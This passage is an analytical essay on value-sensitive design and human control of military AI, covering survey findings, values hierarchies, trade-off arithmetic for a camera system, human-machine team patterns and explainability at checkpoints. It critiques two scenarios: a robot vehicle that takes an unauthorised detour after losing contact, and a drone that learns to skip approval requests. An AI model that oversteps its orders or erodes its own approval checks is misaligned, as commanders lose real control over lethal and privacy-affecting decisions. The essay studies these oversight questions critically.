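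To deal with secrecy, Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023), in *Value Sensitive Design for autonomous weapon systems*, suggests discussing hypothetical systems, or meeting stakeholder groups separately so that classified information does not pass between them. However, a hypothetical system lacks the details in which she finds many of the value choices, such as the number of sensors and the level at which software raises an alarm.

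Scenarios can also influence the answers people give. Ilse Verdiesen and colleagues surveyed Dutch military personnel and civilians about a scenario in which a fast car that the military has identified as carrying weapons approaches from behind a mountain range. Boshuijzen-van Burken points out that soldiers who have served abroad may feel the threat at once, while the scene feels remote to most Dutch civilians. Differences between the two groups' answers may therefore reflect their experience as much as their values.

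Scenarios are better for finding risks than for measuring opinion. *Case Study*, a British training exercise for developers of military AI, describes the best and worst outcomes of a system that recommends decisions to commanders. In the worst case, a commander orders a strike based on flawed data about civilian movements. This leads to two useful requirements. The system should show where its data are uncertain, and it could require further checks before recommending an air strike. Still, the developers in the exercise imagine the civilians instead of consulting real ones.

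With immersion, designers put people in a simulator or a field exercise and watch what they do. A soldier who ranks care above speed on a questionnaire may act differently with an alarm sounding and six seconds left to decide. But immersion is expensive, so few people take part, and they know that nobody will die. It also tends to cast them as operators rather than as the people the system observes. Designers could correct for this by having soldiers play civilians walking towards the camera, though the soldiers wouldn't be in the danger that real civilians face.

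Surveys can reach thousands of people, including those who neither campaign nor work in defence. That matters because, as Boshuijzen-van Burken notes, debates about autonomous weapons polarise quickly, with vocal opponents, quieter supporters and an almost silent majority. The usual weakness of surveys is that respondents can rate safety, speed and human control all as very important, which does not help a designer who cannot provide all three.

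### What 1,980 Australians chose

Economists developed participatory value evaluation to measure what government policies are worth to citizens. Participants see the options a decision-maker is considering and the effects of each, choose among them within a constraint such as a budget, and explain their choices. The Australian researchers replaced the policies with design features, so participants who wanted more human control had to give up something else.

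Between March and May 2023, 1,980 Australians from an online panel completed the survey, and the researchers weighted their answers to match the population by age, gender and education. Before the design tasks, 54 per cent of participants supported autonomous systems that can select and attack targets, while 33 per cent did not.

In the first task, participants improved an autonomous submarine that clears mines. By default, it detonated a mine without human permission if it was 99 per cent certain that it had found one. Participants could move four sliders to add human control, sonar sensors, batteries, or components from Australia and its allies. Their budget covered at most about a quarter of what was on offer. About 31 per cent left the submarine fully autonomous, and 61 per cent moved the human-control slider one step, so that the submarine needed permission whenever it was less than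 99 per cent certain. Only about 7 per cent required permission every time.

The second task described a bomb-dropping drone that had hit its intended target in 98 per cent of cases, which means 20 misdirected strikes in 1,000. Participants could choose among seven features. The most popular were video recordings of the bombings (40 per cent), an emergency communication system (39 per cent) and spare battery power (32 per cent). Only 28 per cent chose human-assisted decision-making, and 18 per cent chose a clasp that would let the drone spread seeds.

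The researchers then grouped people who had made similar choices. For the drone, 58 per cent of people belonged to a group in which nobody chose human assistance, and 19 per cent to one in which almost everyone did. People who had opposed autonomous systems at the start chose many different combinations of features, as the others did, and not all of them chose the most human control available.

The written explanations help make sense of this. Participants often wanted people to control the drone because it would fly over places where people live. They cared less about human control of the submarine because a mistake deep under water would probably hurt no one. Some would give up human control if the machine was reliable enough. The researchers had offered video recordings for accountability, but the explanations showed that participants more often wanted them to establish what had happened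 or to improve the drone. Similarly, the researchers had treated human control as valuable in itself, whereas participants mostly saw it as protection against mistakes.

The percentages depend on the menu and the prices. More participants would probably have chosen human assistance if it had cost less, so the 28 per cent figure does not measure how many Australians want a human involved in bombing decisions. The two tasks also differed in machine, format and the values on offer, so the researchers could not isolate what caused the different choices. Participants also had little time to think. An invitation to the study from DMTC, an Australian defence technology organisation, allowed ten minutes for the submarine task and five for the drone task.

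A bigger problem is that both machines were autonomous by default, and participants had to buy human control as an extra. They could not cancel the drone, and an opponent of it who spent nothing would have left it as autonomous as before. In the submarine task, 9 per cent of participants fell into a group that changed nothing. The researchers suggest technical difficulties, lack of interest or careless answers, but some may have been protesting. A better test would have started half the participants with a drone under full human control and made them pay for autonomy.

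### From value to norm to requirement

Even a perfect survey would give an engineer only general words such as "reliability" and "care". The Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel connects these to specifications through a values hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. In slides for KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, he distinguishes conceptualisation, in which designers clarify what a value means in general, from specification, in which they make it definite enough to guide decisions in a particular context.

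Delft Design for Values (2018) recounts Van de Poel's example of housing for chickens. The value is animal welfare. One norm is that hens should have enough living space, and a requirement might then set a minimum area per hen. European rules for hens in enriched cages set it at 750 square centimetres, about a fifth more than a sheet of A4 paper. That may be too little space to satisfy the norm, let alone ensure the hens' welfare.

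The doubt is legitimate because the steps are not deductions. As designers move down the hierarchy, they add information about the setting and make judgements that others can dispute. As they move up, they ask what each requirement is for. A set of requirements is adequate only if a product that meets them all also meets the norm, and meeting the norms serves the value.

Recording these links in the hierarchy lets people object when a change to a requirement would weaken the value behind it. Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues, in *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems*, find that software quality models capture a system's properties but not the stakeholder values those properties should support. An engineer who knows only the required figure may lower it to save money without realising what it protects.

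Designers still need a way to produce the hierarchy with stakeholders. Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues at TNO, including Akrum and Heijnen, have developed workshops for identifying and specifying values. They based the workshops on an application that detects and prevents flare-ups of a chronic lung disease. Patients and doctors want roughly the same thing from such an application, so the case does not show how the workshops would work when stakeholders' interests conflict as sharply as those of a guard and a passing driver.

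Value-sensitive design requires designers to return to the stakeholders after each technical step, which is harder in defence because procurement is slow. Boshuijzen-van Burken warns that whoever did the conceptual work may have moved to another task by the time a second round is due. She found no published case in which a team had taken an autonomous system through the conceptual, empirical and technical investigations.

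### Settling a value tension

In a hypothetical example, an army wants a camera system that watches the road to a field hospital and marks approaching people who appear hostile. A soldier decides what to do about them. The value is the protection of people who care for the wounded. The norm is that the system must not mark people who wear a protected emblem, such as the red cross or red crescent, as hostile. The requirements state how many emblems the system may miss, at what distance and in what light, and how long it may take.

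Going back up the hierarchy reveals gaps. The law protects medics because of the work they do, and the emblem only makes them recognisable, so a medic who has lost her armband keeps her protection. An attacker might wear a stolen armband, although the law forbids it, and a system that never marks a wearer as hostile would let him through. The team could therefore have the system report the emblem and leave the soldier to judge the wearer. The team also needs a requirement about detecting attackers, since a system that never marked anyone as hostile would satisfy the norm.

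Suppose the engineers offer two designs that detect attackers equally well. Design A misses 1 emblem in 1,000 and takes 9 seconds. Design B misses 10 in 1,000 and takes 2 seconds. Whenever either design misses an emblem, it marks the wearer as hostile. The team faces a value tension, meaning that serving one value undermines another. Design B gives the soldier more time to react but puts the medics at greater risk.

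The team could set a threshold. If it allows at most 2 misses per 1,000, it has to reject design B, however fast B is. Alternatively, the team could weigh the two values against each other. Let *w* be the number of extra misses per 1,000 that the team would accept to save one second. The total penalty is then 1 + 9*w* for design A and 10 + 2*w* for design B. B has the lower penalty if 7*w* is greater than 9, so *w* must exceed about 1.3. The team would therefore choose B if it would accept more than 9 extra misses per 1,000 to save 7 seconds.

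Both methods depend on a number that someone has to justify. Over 5,000 encounters with medics, A would mark about 5 of them as hostile and B about 50. A threshold prevents the army from trading the safety of medics for speed, which suits a duty the law treats as firm. But thresholds can give odd results near the limit. The same threshold would reject a design that misses 2.1 emblems per 1,000 and takes one second, but accept one that misses 2 and takes half a minute. If the team also sets a limit of 5 seconds, neither A nor B is acceptable.

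A threshold must also be testable. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a design misses no more than 2 emblems in 1,000, testers could present about 1,500 emblems and require it to recognise every one. Design A, whose true miss rate is 1 in 1,000, would have about a 22 per cent chance of passing. A test that allowed a miss or two would pass Design A more often, but it would need still more emblems. The team has to budget for this testing when it writes the requirement.

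Van de Poel discusses other ways of settling such tensions. In cost-benefit analysis, designers convert everything into money, so they would have to put a price on marking a medic as hostile. Under the maximin rule, they choose the design whose lowest score on any value is highest. This also requires a common scale, so that they can compare a poor score for speed with a poor score for care. If designers reject a common scale and only rank three or more designs from best to worst on each value, then by Arrow's impossibility theorem no rule can combine the rankings while satisfying a few conditions that seem reasonable.

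Sometimes the best answer is to rethink the norm or invent something better. A third design could show "person approaching" after 2 seconds and withhold any hostile mark until the slower check finishes. The soldier would get an early warning but have to wait for the rest of the information. Such designs can reduce a tension but seldom remove it, and even a single value can lead to conflicting requirements. Boshuijzen-van Burken gives the example of pistols with the safety catch built into the trigger. The catch protects the user and bystanders from accidental shots, but the user has no separate lever to release before firing, so the person in front of the gun loses a moment of safety.

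In the camera example, the soldier gains the seven seconds and the medics bear the nine additional misses. If only soldiers come to the workshop, *w* will probably be too high.

### Objections to the method in defence

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that value-sensitive design has no ethical theory with which to answer questions such as why the medics' safety should count for as much as the soldier's. A team can find out what people value, but that does not show what they ought to value. According to Boshuijzen-van Burken, Jacobs and Huldtgren made the related criticism in 2018 that designers without explicit ethical commitments cannot tell moral values from mere preferences, and may build what the majority wants even if it severely harms a minority. Verdiesen's survey illustrates the difficulty, since her list of important values includes anxiety and expectations, which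 are hardly values, alongside human dignity and fairness.

Friedman's defenders can reply that the method has some commitments, since she and David Hendry regard justice as an objective value in every project. That rules out designs that ignore the medics, but it does not determine *w*. Jacobs and Huldtgren want designers to make their ethical commitments explicit, which designers can do without agreeing on a theory. Two designers could sign the same requirement for a threshold of 2, one because medics save many lives and the other because nobody may trade away the safety of people who are helping others.

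The objection therefore succeeds against a team that presents a workshop's outcome as the right answer, but it is weaker if the team writes down beforehand which claims it will treat as fixed. People will still disagree about some hard cases, such as how much extra risk soldiers should accept to protect strangers, and the team will then need an argument that the method cannot provide.

In 2021 Steven Umbrello and Van de Poel proposed three changes to value-sensitive design for use with AI, which partly meet the objection. The first is to adopt published principles of AI for social good as norms, so that designers do not depend on stakeholders alone. The second is to distinguish values that a system must respect from values that it should promote, such as those behind the United Nations' development goals. The third is to continue the design process throughout a system's life, because a system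 that learns can acquire properties that nobody designed.

The third change fits military AI well and resembles the feedback loop that Heijnen and colleagues propose. The first fits less well because one of the principles concerns the consent of people whose data the system uses, and an army will not ask everyone on the road to the hospital for consent. The second change would make designers more candid. A submarine that clears mines from a shipping lane promotes something good for the people who live there, but the designers of a targeting system would have to admit that it may do no more than respect certain limits.

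Another worry is that a method built on stakeholders' values could let soldiers' preferences override the law. Even if every soldier in a workshop preferred a particular design, that would not make its use lawful. Umbrello's suggestion to include mainly military stakeholders' values in the design of autonomous weapons increases this worry. Boshuijzen-van Burken objects that the suggestion undermines Umbrello's claim that the method could make such weapons more acceptable to society.

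The reply is to treat the law as a minimum. Designers turn legal duties into thresholds, and stakeholders weigh their preferences only among designs that meet those thresholds. This is right but incomplete, because no treaty specifies how many emblems a camera may miss. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and soldiers know much about what is feasible. They should therefore give evidence about the threshold but not make the final decision. Boshuijzen-van Burken also warns against equating an ethical weapon with one that has the laws of war programmed into it, since engineers still make moral choices that no legal rule settles, as in the base gate example.

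Public opinion has a small place in the law. Under the Martens clause, which dates from 1899, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people in cases that no specific treaty covers. Some opponents of fully autonomous weapons argue that the clause applies because of the public outcry against these weapons. The Australian figures offer little support for this argument, because more participants supported such systems than opposed them. However, one country's answers are poor evidence of what is supposed to be the conscience of all humanity.

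The most uncomfortable objection is that careful design may lend legitimacy to weapons that should not exist. UNSW Canberra, where Boshuijzen-van Burken works, makes a similar connection when it presents her research, claiming that designing with ethical values in mind makes society far more likely to accept technologies. The Australian government funded the work through a defence research centre, and at least one participant in the survey suspected that its purpose was to reach a convenient conclusion about autonomous drones. Boshuijzen-van Burken openly assumes that weapons are not evil in themselves if states use them lawfully and for justice, so her research does not examine the objectors' main concern, which is whether these weapons should exist at all.

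Defenders of the method can answer that finding out what is wrong with a weapon can also provide reasons to reject it. Boshuijzen-van Burken wants ethicists and designers to discuss why anyone would want autonomous weapons at all. This defense holds only if the discussion can end in rejecting the weapon. The team would need the authority to recommend cancellation, stakeholders would need to be offered that option, and the ministry would have to publish at least some of the cases in which it rejected a weapon. Without such cases, outsiders cannot tell whether the process is a real test or a formality.

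Refusal can also be wrong. Boshuijzen-van Burken cites the philosopher Bradley Strawser and the roboticist Ronald Arkin for the view that there may be a moral obligation to develop and use autonomous weapons. Strawser argues that commanders should not expose soldiers to lethal risks when they could avoid doing so without losing anything of moral importance. He applied this argument to remotely piloted aircraft, so it does not automatically extend to weapons that choose their own targets. Arkin's argument does extend to them. A robot need not fear for its survival, so it could hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military* makes a broader case for using AI to support decisions, where human weaknesses such as fatigue and bias also lead to deaths.

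The strength of this argument depends on what people would do without the machine. If the army rejects both camera designs, a tired soldier has to spot the armbands alone. Suppose she misses 20 in 1,000. Then even design B would halve the number of medics at risk, and rejecting it because it fails a threshold of 2 would leave them worse off. If she misses only 1 in 2,000, both designs would put more medics in danger. The army cannot know which case applies until it measures how well its soldiers do unaided. It should also consider cheaper remedies, such as better lighting on the road to the hospital.

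## Dividing decisions between people and machines

Once a design team has its requirements, it has to settle who makes each decision and when. Van Diggelen and colleagues do this with team design patterns, which are reusable diagrams of who does what. In these, people and machines hold up blocks that stand for moral and non-moral tasks. The people are drawn with hearts because they can bring emotion and intuition to a decision, while most of the machines are drawn without hearts.

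Van Diggelen and colleagues use a surveillance drone as their running example. Flying lower lets the drone see more but intrudes more on the people below. A machine can choose the height over empty fields, where the decision is technical, but over a village it becomes a moral decision because someone has to choose between a thorough search and the residents' privacy.

### Six ways to set the drone's height

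The operator and the software can work on the moral task together. The software might estimate that a low flight would cover every alley but film about 40 people in their courtyards, while a high flight would miss a fifth of the alleys. The operator then chooses. This arrangement suits decisions that depend on calculations a person cannot do in her head, if she has time to consider the result. It saves her little work because she still makes every decision. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) add that the advice may bias people without their noticing.

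Advice can change people's moral judgements. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months in a command simulation with a human or humanoid robot adviser. The cadets then had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians, 30 cadets changed their answers. The proportions were similar for the two kinds of adviser, at 20 of 41 cadets with the robot and 10 of 21 with the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed their answers again. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their minds simply because the researchers asked again, but answers that change this easily are still a weak safeguard against bad advice.

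Alternatively, the drone flies its planned low route while the operator monitors it and takes over if she sees civilians. This pattern suits missions in which moral problems are rare, easy to spot and slow to develop. *Teaming up with information agents* (2021) points out two things designers often overlook: control passes through a handover phase rather than all at once, and monitoring takes up some of the person's attention even when the machine does all the work. A drone travelling at 15 metres per second covers 300 metres in the 20 seconds an operator might need to understand the scene, and by then it may have crossed the village. The pattern also has a privacy flaw, because the drone has already filmed the civilians by the time the operator sees them.

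The operator can avoid this by deciding before take-off that the drone must not fly low over civilians. She completes the moral part of the task during preparation, and the drone does the rest. This pattern suits foreseeable situations and flights when the radio link may fail. It works badly when events depart from the plan. For example, if a house collapses and people wave for help, the rule keeps the drone too high to see who is trapped. The rule also depends on the drone recognising civilians. Forbidding low flight over a marked built-up area would be safer, since the drone can check its position against a map.

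In an army, several people usually share this prior control. A commander might decide that privacy comes before complete coverage, a briefing officer might mark the streets concerned, and the operator might load them into the drone. As with other military orders, each person uses newer information to make the earlier order more precise. However, details can be lost between steps. Suppose the briefing officer leaves out a refugee camp because he assumes the commander has already dealt with it, and the operator assumes the map is complete. The drone will then fly low over the camp, although nobody decided that it should.

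A last human check can catch such mistakes. The drone follows the plan but requests the operator's approval before it descends near houses, so she can consider what is happening at that moment. The delay is worth it when an action is hard to undo, such as firing a weapon. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest that the pattern may also spare drone pilots some of the distress of killing people from far away, but this is doubtful because a pilot who personally confirms each strike might suffer more. The check also needs a default in case the operator doesn't answer. A surveillance drone can stay high, but a gun at a base gate has no safe default. After hundreds of sensible requests, an operator may also start approving them without looking.

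The remaining pattern gives the machine only enough moral reasoning to recognise that a situation is morally sensitive. The drone flies by itself, detects people in a courtyard and alerts the operator, who decides what to do. One operator can then supervise more drones than she could watch. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, asks how a machine should choose which tasks to hand to people and how this affects those people and the team. The choice is especially hard here because, as *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) acknowledges, designers still have to work out what a machine needs to recognise an ethically significant situation. Failures are also hard to notice, because a drone that does not recognise a funeral sends no alert, and nobody is watching the screen. Designers can make the drone more sensitive, but then the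 operator will receive more needless alerts.

Van Diggelen and colleagues also describe a drone with a full model of morality, which would choose its own height. They consider the technology immature and note that some people think it incompatible with meaningful human control. Yet they allow that humans might indirectly control such a machine if all its values came from humans. This concession is too generous because it would let a machine make any moral decision, provided that people had supplied its values. Their own definition of meaningful human control requires that machines make no moral decisions.

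### Time and information

People can deal with a moral problem before it arises, through prior control, or as it arises, through real-time control. Someone who sets a drone's flying height a week ahead can consult a lawyer but cannot know that a wedding will fill the main street. An operator who sees the wedding may have only ten seconds to decide.

Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making moral decisions in advance as far as possible and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. This is a reasonable default, but deciding early makes sense only if later information would seldom change the answer, or if the person on the spot could not use that information well. Suppose that staying high is the right choice on 95 of 100 flights over a village. An operator with ten seconds to think chooses correctly on 90, so a fixed rule to stay high does better, even though its author knew less.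 With two minutes, she chooses correctly on 98 and does better than the rule. The kind of mistake also matters. If the rule fails on the five flights where someone is trapped under rubble, the team may prefer the operator with ten seconds, even though she makes ten mistakes.

People may also feel less responsible for decisions whose effects they see only later. Van der Waa and colleagues asked experienced ambulance nurses to play a doctor in a simulated pandemic with too few hospital places. The nurses worked with an artificial agent in three team designs that gave it different amounts of autonomy. They felt in control when the consequences of a decision soon became noticeable, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences emerged much later. The study was exploratory, and the nurses' sense of control may not match the control they actually had. Still, an officer who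 writes a rule for drones in March and never hears what the drones did in May is in a similar position. An army that relies on prior control should therefore report the results to the people who wrote the rules.

Prior control also saves work. Soldiers who tried out TNO's robot-dog concept wanted meaningful control, but not if it meant approving many of the robot's activities. Suppose that one supervisor has eight robots, each of which sends her a question every 6 minutes, and that she needs 45 seconds to answer each question. Answering eight questions takes 8 × 45 = 360 seconds, which is the full 6 minutes. She could keep up only if the questions arrived at even intervals and nobody interrupted her. In practice several questions will arrive at once, she will have no spare time to clear the backlog, and some answers will come too late to be useful.

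If the unit settles two thirds of the questions in advance, the person answering the rest is busy for 2 minutes in every 6, or 33 per cent of the time. When questions arrive at random, each waits about 11 seconds on average before she turns to it. If the unit settles only one third in advance, she is busy 67 per cent of the time and the average wait rises to 45 seconds.

Those figures assume that the remaining questions are no harder than the others, which is unlikely because routine questions are the easiest to settle in advance. If the remaining third take two minutes each, she is busy 89 per cent of the time, and the average wait rises to eight minutes. A design team should therefore measure how long the hard questions take before it decides how many robots one person can supervise.

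### Carrying out a decision and making one

Prior control rests on the rule that machines may carry out moral decisions but not make them. The rule seems clear for a guided torpedo, which steers towards a ship that a commander has chosen. It is less clear for an acoustic mine, which waits for the sound of a certain ship. Van Diggelen and colleagues add an unmanned vessel with orders to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat, and place the three weapons on a spectrum from carrying out a decision to making one.

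They also give a stricter version of the rule, which excludes any autonomous behaviour that influences a decision's outcome. Taken literally, this would forbid even the torpedo, because its steering affects whether it hits the right ship. A more useful test is what the human left undecided. The torpedo's commander left only the route undecided. The people who laid the mine left open when it would explode and whether the ship would still be a lawful target by then. The people who sent out the vessel left open what counts as a threat, which is the moral question itself.

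They could make the order more precise, for example by having the vessel fire only on craft that come within 500 metres at more than 30 knots after two radio warnings. The vessel would then have little left to interpret, like the mine, but it would also fire on a rescue boat with a broken radio. So the rule about carrying out decisions helps to establish who made a decision but does not ensure that the decision is good.

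Machine learning makes even the first of these harder. Engineers who label thousands of pictures of boats as threatening or harmless exercise a form of prior control, but they never state the test that the software derives from the pictures, and they may not know what it is. The drone has the same problem if its orders forbid low flight over civilians, because its software has to classify a farmer carrying a rifle as a civilian or not.

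### The moral crumple zone

In Elish's moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash, which protects the technology and its designers. Suppose the supervisor with eight robots supervised eight drones instead, and one of them filmed patients in the courtyard of a clinic. An inquiry finds that she had the authority to take over and did not use it. But the drone's call was waiting behind five others, which would have taken her nearly four minutes to answer, so she did not have control in practice.

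The patterns that depend on a person at the last moment carry the greatest risk of this. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore insist that the moral tasks given to people must be possible to carry out. Before anyone uses the system, designers should compare the time a person needs with the time she will have in the busiest minutes, since an average over the whole mission hides shortages. They should also check that she will have the relevant information and a real alternative. If she won't, and the army uses the system anyway, the people who approved it should answer for the result.

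Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that the supposed responsibility gap is an illusion, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a military AI system. That chain exists, but an inquiry can still blame the wrong person in it. The operator is the easiest to find, because her name is in the log. An inquiry can also wrongly excuse an operator who blames the machine even though she had a clear picture of the situation, working controls and plenty of time.

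### Teammates or tools

Treating machines as teammates is meant to address the weaknesses of supervision. As van Diggelen and colleagues point out, a person who only watches for errors has the dull, time-consuming job of a failsafe. A drone designed as a teammate might detect that its operator is busy with another drone, hold back a minor question, and warn her a minute before it reaches a village. In *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024) expect such teams to understand the situation better and decide faster, while people keep responsibility for the overall mission. Their proposed framework is based on a literature review, so these benefits are still expectations.

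Critics of human-machine teaming can object to the word "team", because soldiers in a team trust one another. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine cannot return that trust. They imagine a supply vehicle that stays close to the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in how its software weighs familiar data. The soldiers might take this for affection and treat the vehicle like a military dog. Their attachment is harmless unless it leads someone to run into enemy fire to save the vehicle, or to trust its advice out of loyalty.

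When people and machines share the thinking, decisions can also shift towards the machine. This may have happened in Gaza, according to Peter Layton's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI. Israeli personnel approved each target that a system called Lavender recommended, but reportedly often after only 20 seconds. Foot soldiers were easier to find than senior commanders and came to dominate the target lists, although they mattered less strategically. Layton wants designers to choose deliberately how much weight the human and the machine each receive, but does not conclude that armies should give up such teams.

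The most far-reaching criticism is that talk of teams legitimises further automation. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* makes this argument from calls for research proposals that the US defence department issued between 2007 and 2023. In a 2022 call, the department's research agency DARPA describes trust as essential to the adoption of autonomy, and lists faster operations and less mental work for soldiers among the benefits. On this reading, teaming research exists partly to make soldiers accept autonomous machines. The phrase "human-machine teaming" also reassures the public that people will stay in control, although the machines are meant to act faster than people can.

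The charge fits those documents, but they show what officials hoped to fund rather than what engineers built, and the critics call their reading indicative rather than comprehensive. Militaries also automate without talking about teams, as they did with the guns that defend ships. A teaming project that ended by giving the machine less to do would count against the charge. The patterns allow this, since a team may find that no arrangement leaves the operator enough time. Meanwhile, designers can build the early warnings and the handover phase without calling the drone a teammate.

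### Teams that learn

Co-learning takes the idea of a team further, because people and machines adapt to each other over time. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, model it with six quantities that rise and fall together: human expertise, AI competence, shared awareness of the situation, trust, the machine's authority and the human's mental workload. As people come to trust the machine and share its picture of the situation, they give it more authority, and uncertainty reduces that authority again. With the weights in their example, the rate at which authority changes is

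0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty.

The model is applied to an imaginary cyberattack that would switch off air defences in a coastal city for an hour but might also cut hospital data links. A human and an AI system assess whether the attack would be proportionate. For the first half hour they learn from each other, and the machine's authority grows. Then trust collapses and the machine abruptly loses authority, and the expected military advantage falls with it. The proportionality score is positive for only 44 per cent of the period, so the planners would have to delay, change or abandon the attack.

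Maathuis and Cools conclude that the model is effective, but they did not test it with people, and the simulation mainly shows what follows from its equations. Military advantage falls partly because the model makes it depend on the machine's authority. The lawfulness of an attack should not depend on how much the planners trust their software at that moment. Uncertainty also does little to limit the machine's authority. At the start, trust is 0.40, shared awareness is 0.25 and uncertainty is 0.35, so authority rises at a rate of 0.18. Uncertainty would have to triple, to about 1.07, before it outweighed trust and shared awareness. If uncertainty cannot exceed 1, authority cannot start to fall under this equation until trust or shared awareness has fallen.

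Maathuis and Cools cite a 2025 experiment by Karel van den Bosch, Akrum and others, in which people and a robot practised urban search and rescue. Structured co-learning could improve people's understanding of the robot, but it did not necessarily improve the teams' performance. Better understanding is still valuable for meaningful human control, because people can hardly control a machine whose behaviour they cannot predict.

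A machine that learns can also undo that understanding. Suppose a tired operator approves ten low flights over houses without checking them properly. If the drone learns from her answers, it may stop requesting approval for such flights and make her careless approvals its policy. Designers could let the drone learn the safest route through a valley from experience, but require a person to approve any change to when it must ask for a moral decision.

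### From control to command

Hepworth and colleagues would replace meaningful human control with meaningful human command. They think that control implies constant supervision, which is slow, gives the enemy a radio link to attack and defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine. Their model is mission command, which many Western armies profess to follow. A commander states the purpose of a mission, the desired result and the limits, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. The machine would act as a subordinate, and the commander would remain accountable.

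They illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that takes an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and puts concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour without a reply. The commander approves the detour on hearing of it, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

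Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative a good human subordinate would show. But the detour trades the casualty's time against the risk of discovery, which makes it a moral decision by van Diggelen and colleagues' definition. The order did not cover a lost radio link, so the vehicle filled the gap by interpreting the commander's intent. Approval halfway through the detour came too late to count as control. Because the detour worked, the choice may also look better than it was. Hepworth and colleagues nevertheless use the story to revise an earlier, more cautious assessment of whether machines can follow a commander's intent.

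The surveillance drone shows why the change of terms matters. Its commander might order it to find out whether fighters are using the village, without alienating the people who live there. The drone would then have to weigh a thorough search against privacy and choose its own height, as it would with a full model of morality. Hepworth and colleagues also envisage a machine dividing its mission into parts and delegating them to other machines. A drone several steps down the chain of delegation might choose its height based on an intent that no human had put into words for it.

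Command and control are closer than this contrast suggests. Van Diggelen and colleagues do not require constant supervision either, and both approaches depend on whether the commander has settled the moral questions before she delegates. Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, modelled it on advance care directives, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. The commander of the robot vehicle could have given a similar instruction for a lost link. It might have allowed a detour of up to 10 per cent if the casualty was stable, and otherwise required the vehicle to return to the last point where it had a signal. She would not have known about the tree, but she would have made the choice between delay for the casualty and the risk of discovery.

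## Explanations a military user can act on

Even if a commander carefully settles the moral questions in advance, the people working with a machine still have to judge when to disregard it. An explanation helps them if it leads to an action, such as checking a fact, waiting for a better view or overruling the machine. In an invented example, software that watches the road to a military camp marks a white pickup truck as hostile and displays "82 per cent". A soldier at the checkpoint must decide whether to wave the truck through, stop it at a distance or sound the alarm.

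### Four explanations of one alert

The software adds up points. Every vehicle starts at −2.2. This truck gets 1.6 points because it sits low on its springs, 1.4 because it has passed the checkpoint three times that day and 0.9 because its number plate is not in the local register. It loses 0.2 because it is driving slowly. The total, *s*, is 1.5. The software converts this into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), which gives 82 per cent. It raises an alert at 70 per cent or more.

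A feature attribution shows how much each feature contributed to the result, here the list of points. A soldier can quickly read it as a row of bars, and it can expose a bias, for instance if the truck's colour has a large bar. But as van der Waa and colleagues point out, it does not explain why a feature matters. The truck's low springs, for example, could mean it is carrying explosives or bags of cement.

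The software could also show similar past cases. For example, it could show that of the 20 most similar vehicles, 12 were hostile and 8 belonged to builders. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest using past cases to justify a stated confidence. To save effort, the display could show only how often the machine was right in those cases. The soldier should know where the cases came from, because the army usually finds out whether a vehicle was hostile only if soldiers stopped and searched it. Hostile vehicles that they waved through may be missing or counted as harmless.

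A counterfactual explanation shows the soldier what would have changed the output. If the plate had been in the register, the total would have been 0.6 and the probability 65 per cent, too low for an alert. The register may be out of date, which she could check with one radio call. Even without an alert, though, the truck could be dangerous, because attackers can steal a registered one. A contrastive explanation is similar but compares two outputs, such as "hostile" and "delivery". It is easiest to provide when there are only two possible outputs, because otherwise the software has to guess which alternative the soldier has in mind.

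Stated uncertainty, the "82 per cent" on the screen, is the quickest explanation to read and the easiest to misunderstand, because the figure is right only where hostile vehicles are about as common as they were in the developers' data. If half the vehicles in that data were hostile, 82 per cent corresponds to odds of about 4.5 to 1 that a vehicle is hostile. If only 1 vehicle in 100 on this road is hostile, the same evidence gives odds of 4.5 to 99, or a probability of about 4 per cent.

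The source of the uncertainty matters too. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, distinguish uncertainty due to missing data, which more data can reduce, from irreducible uncertainty due to the randomness of the world. If dust hides the plate, the soldier can wait for a clearer picture, but waiting will not help her much if attackers and builders drive the same overloaded trucks.

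### Explanations that do not match the computation

In this example the attribution is exact, because the software adds up those points. A neural network, by contrast, can calculate with tens of millions of parameters, which no person can follow, as Schraagen (2024) notes in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*. Engineers therefore often use a second procedure to estimate which parts of a picture mattered, and the estimate can be wrong. For example, the explanation may highlight the springs when the network responded to the grey tint of the night camera, because most hostile trucks in the training pictures arrived at night. The soldier would then have a plausible reason that has little to do with what triggered the alert.

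Engineers can test for this by changing the feature the explanation highlights. If the score hardly changes when they edit the picture to make the truck sit level, the springs were probably not the main reason for the score. Nobody can run such a test at the checkpoint, so engineers have to do it before delivery and again after each update.

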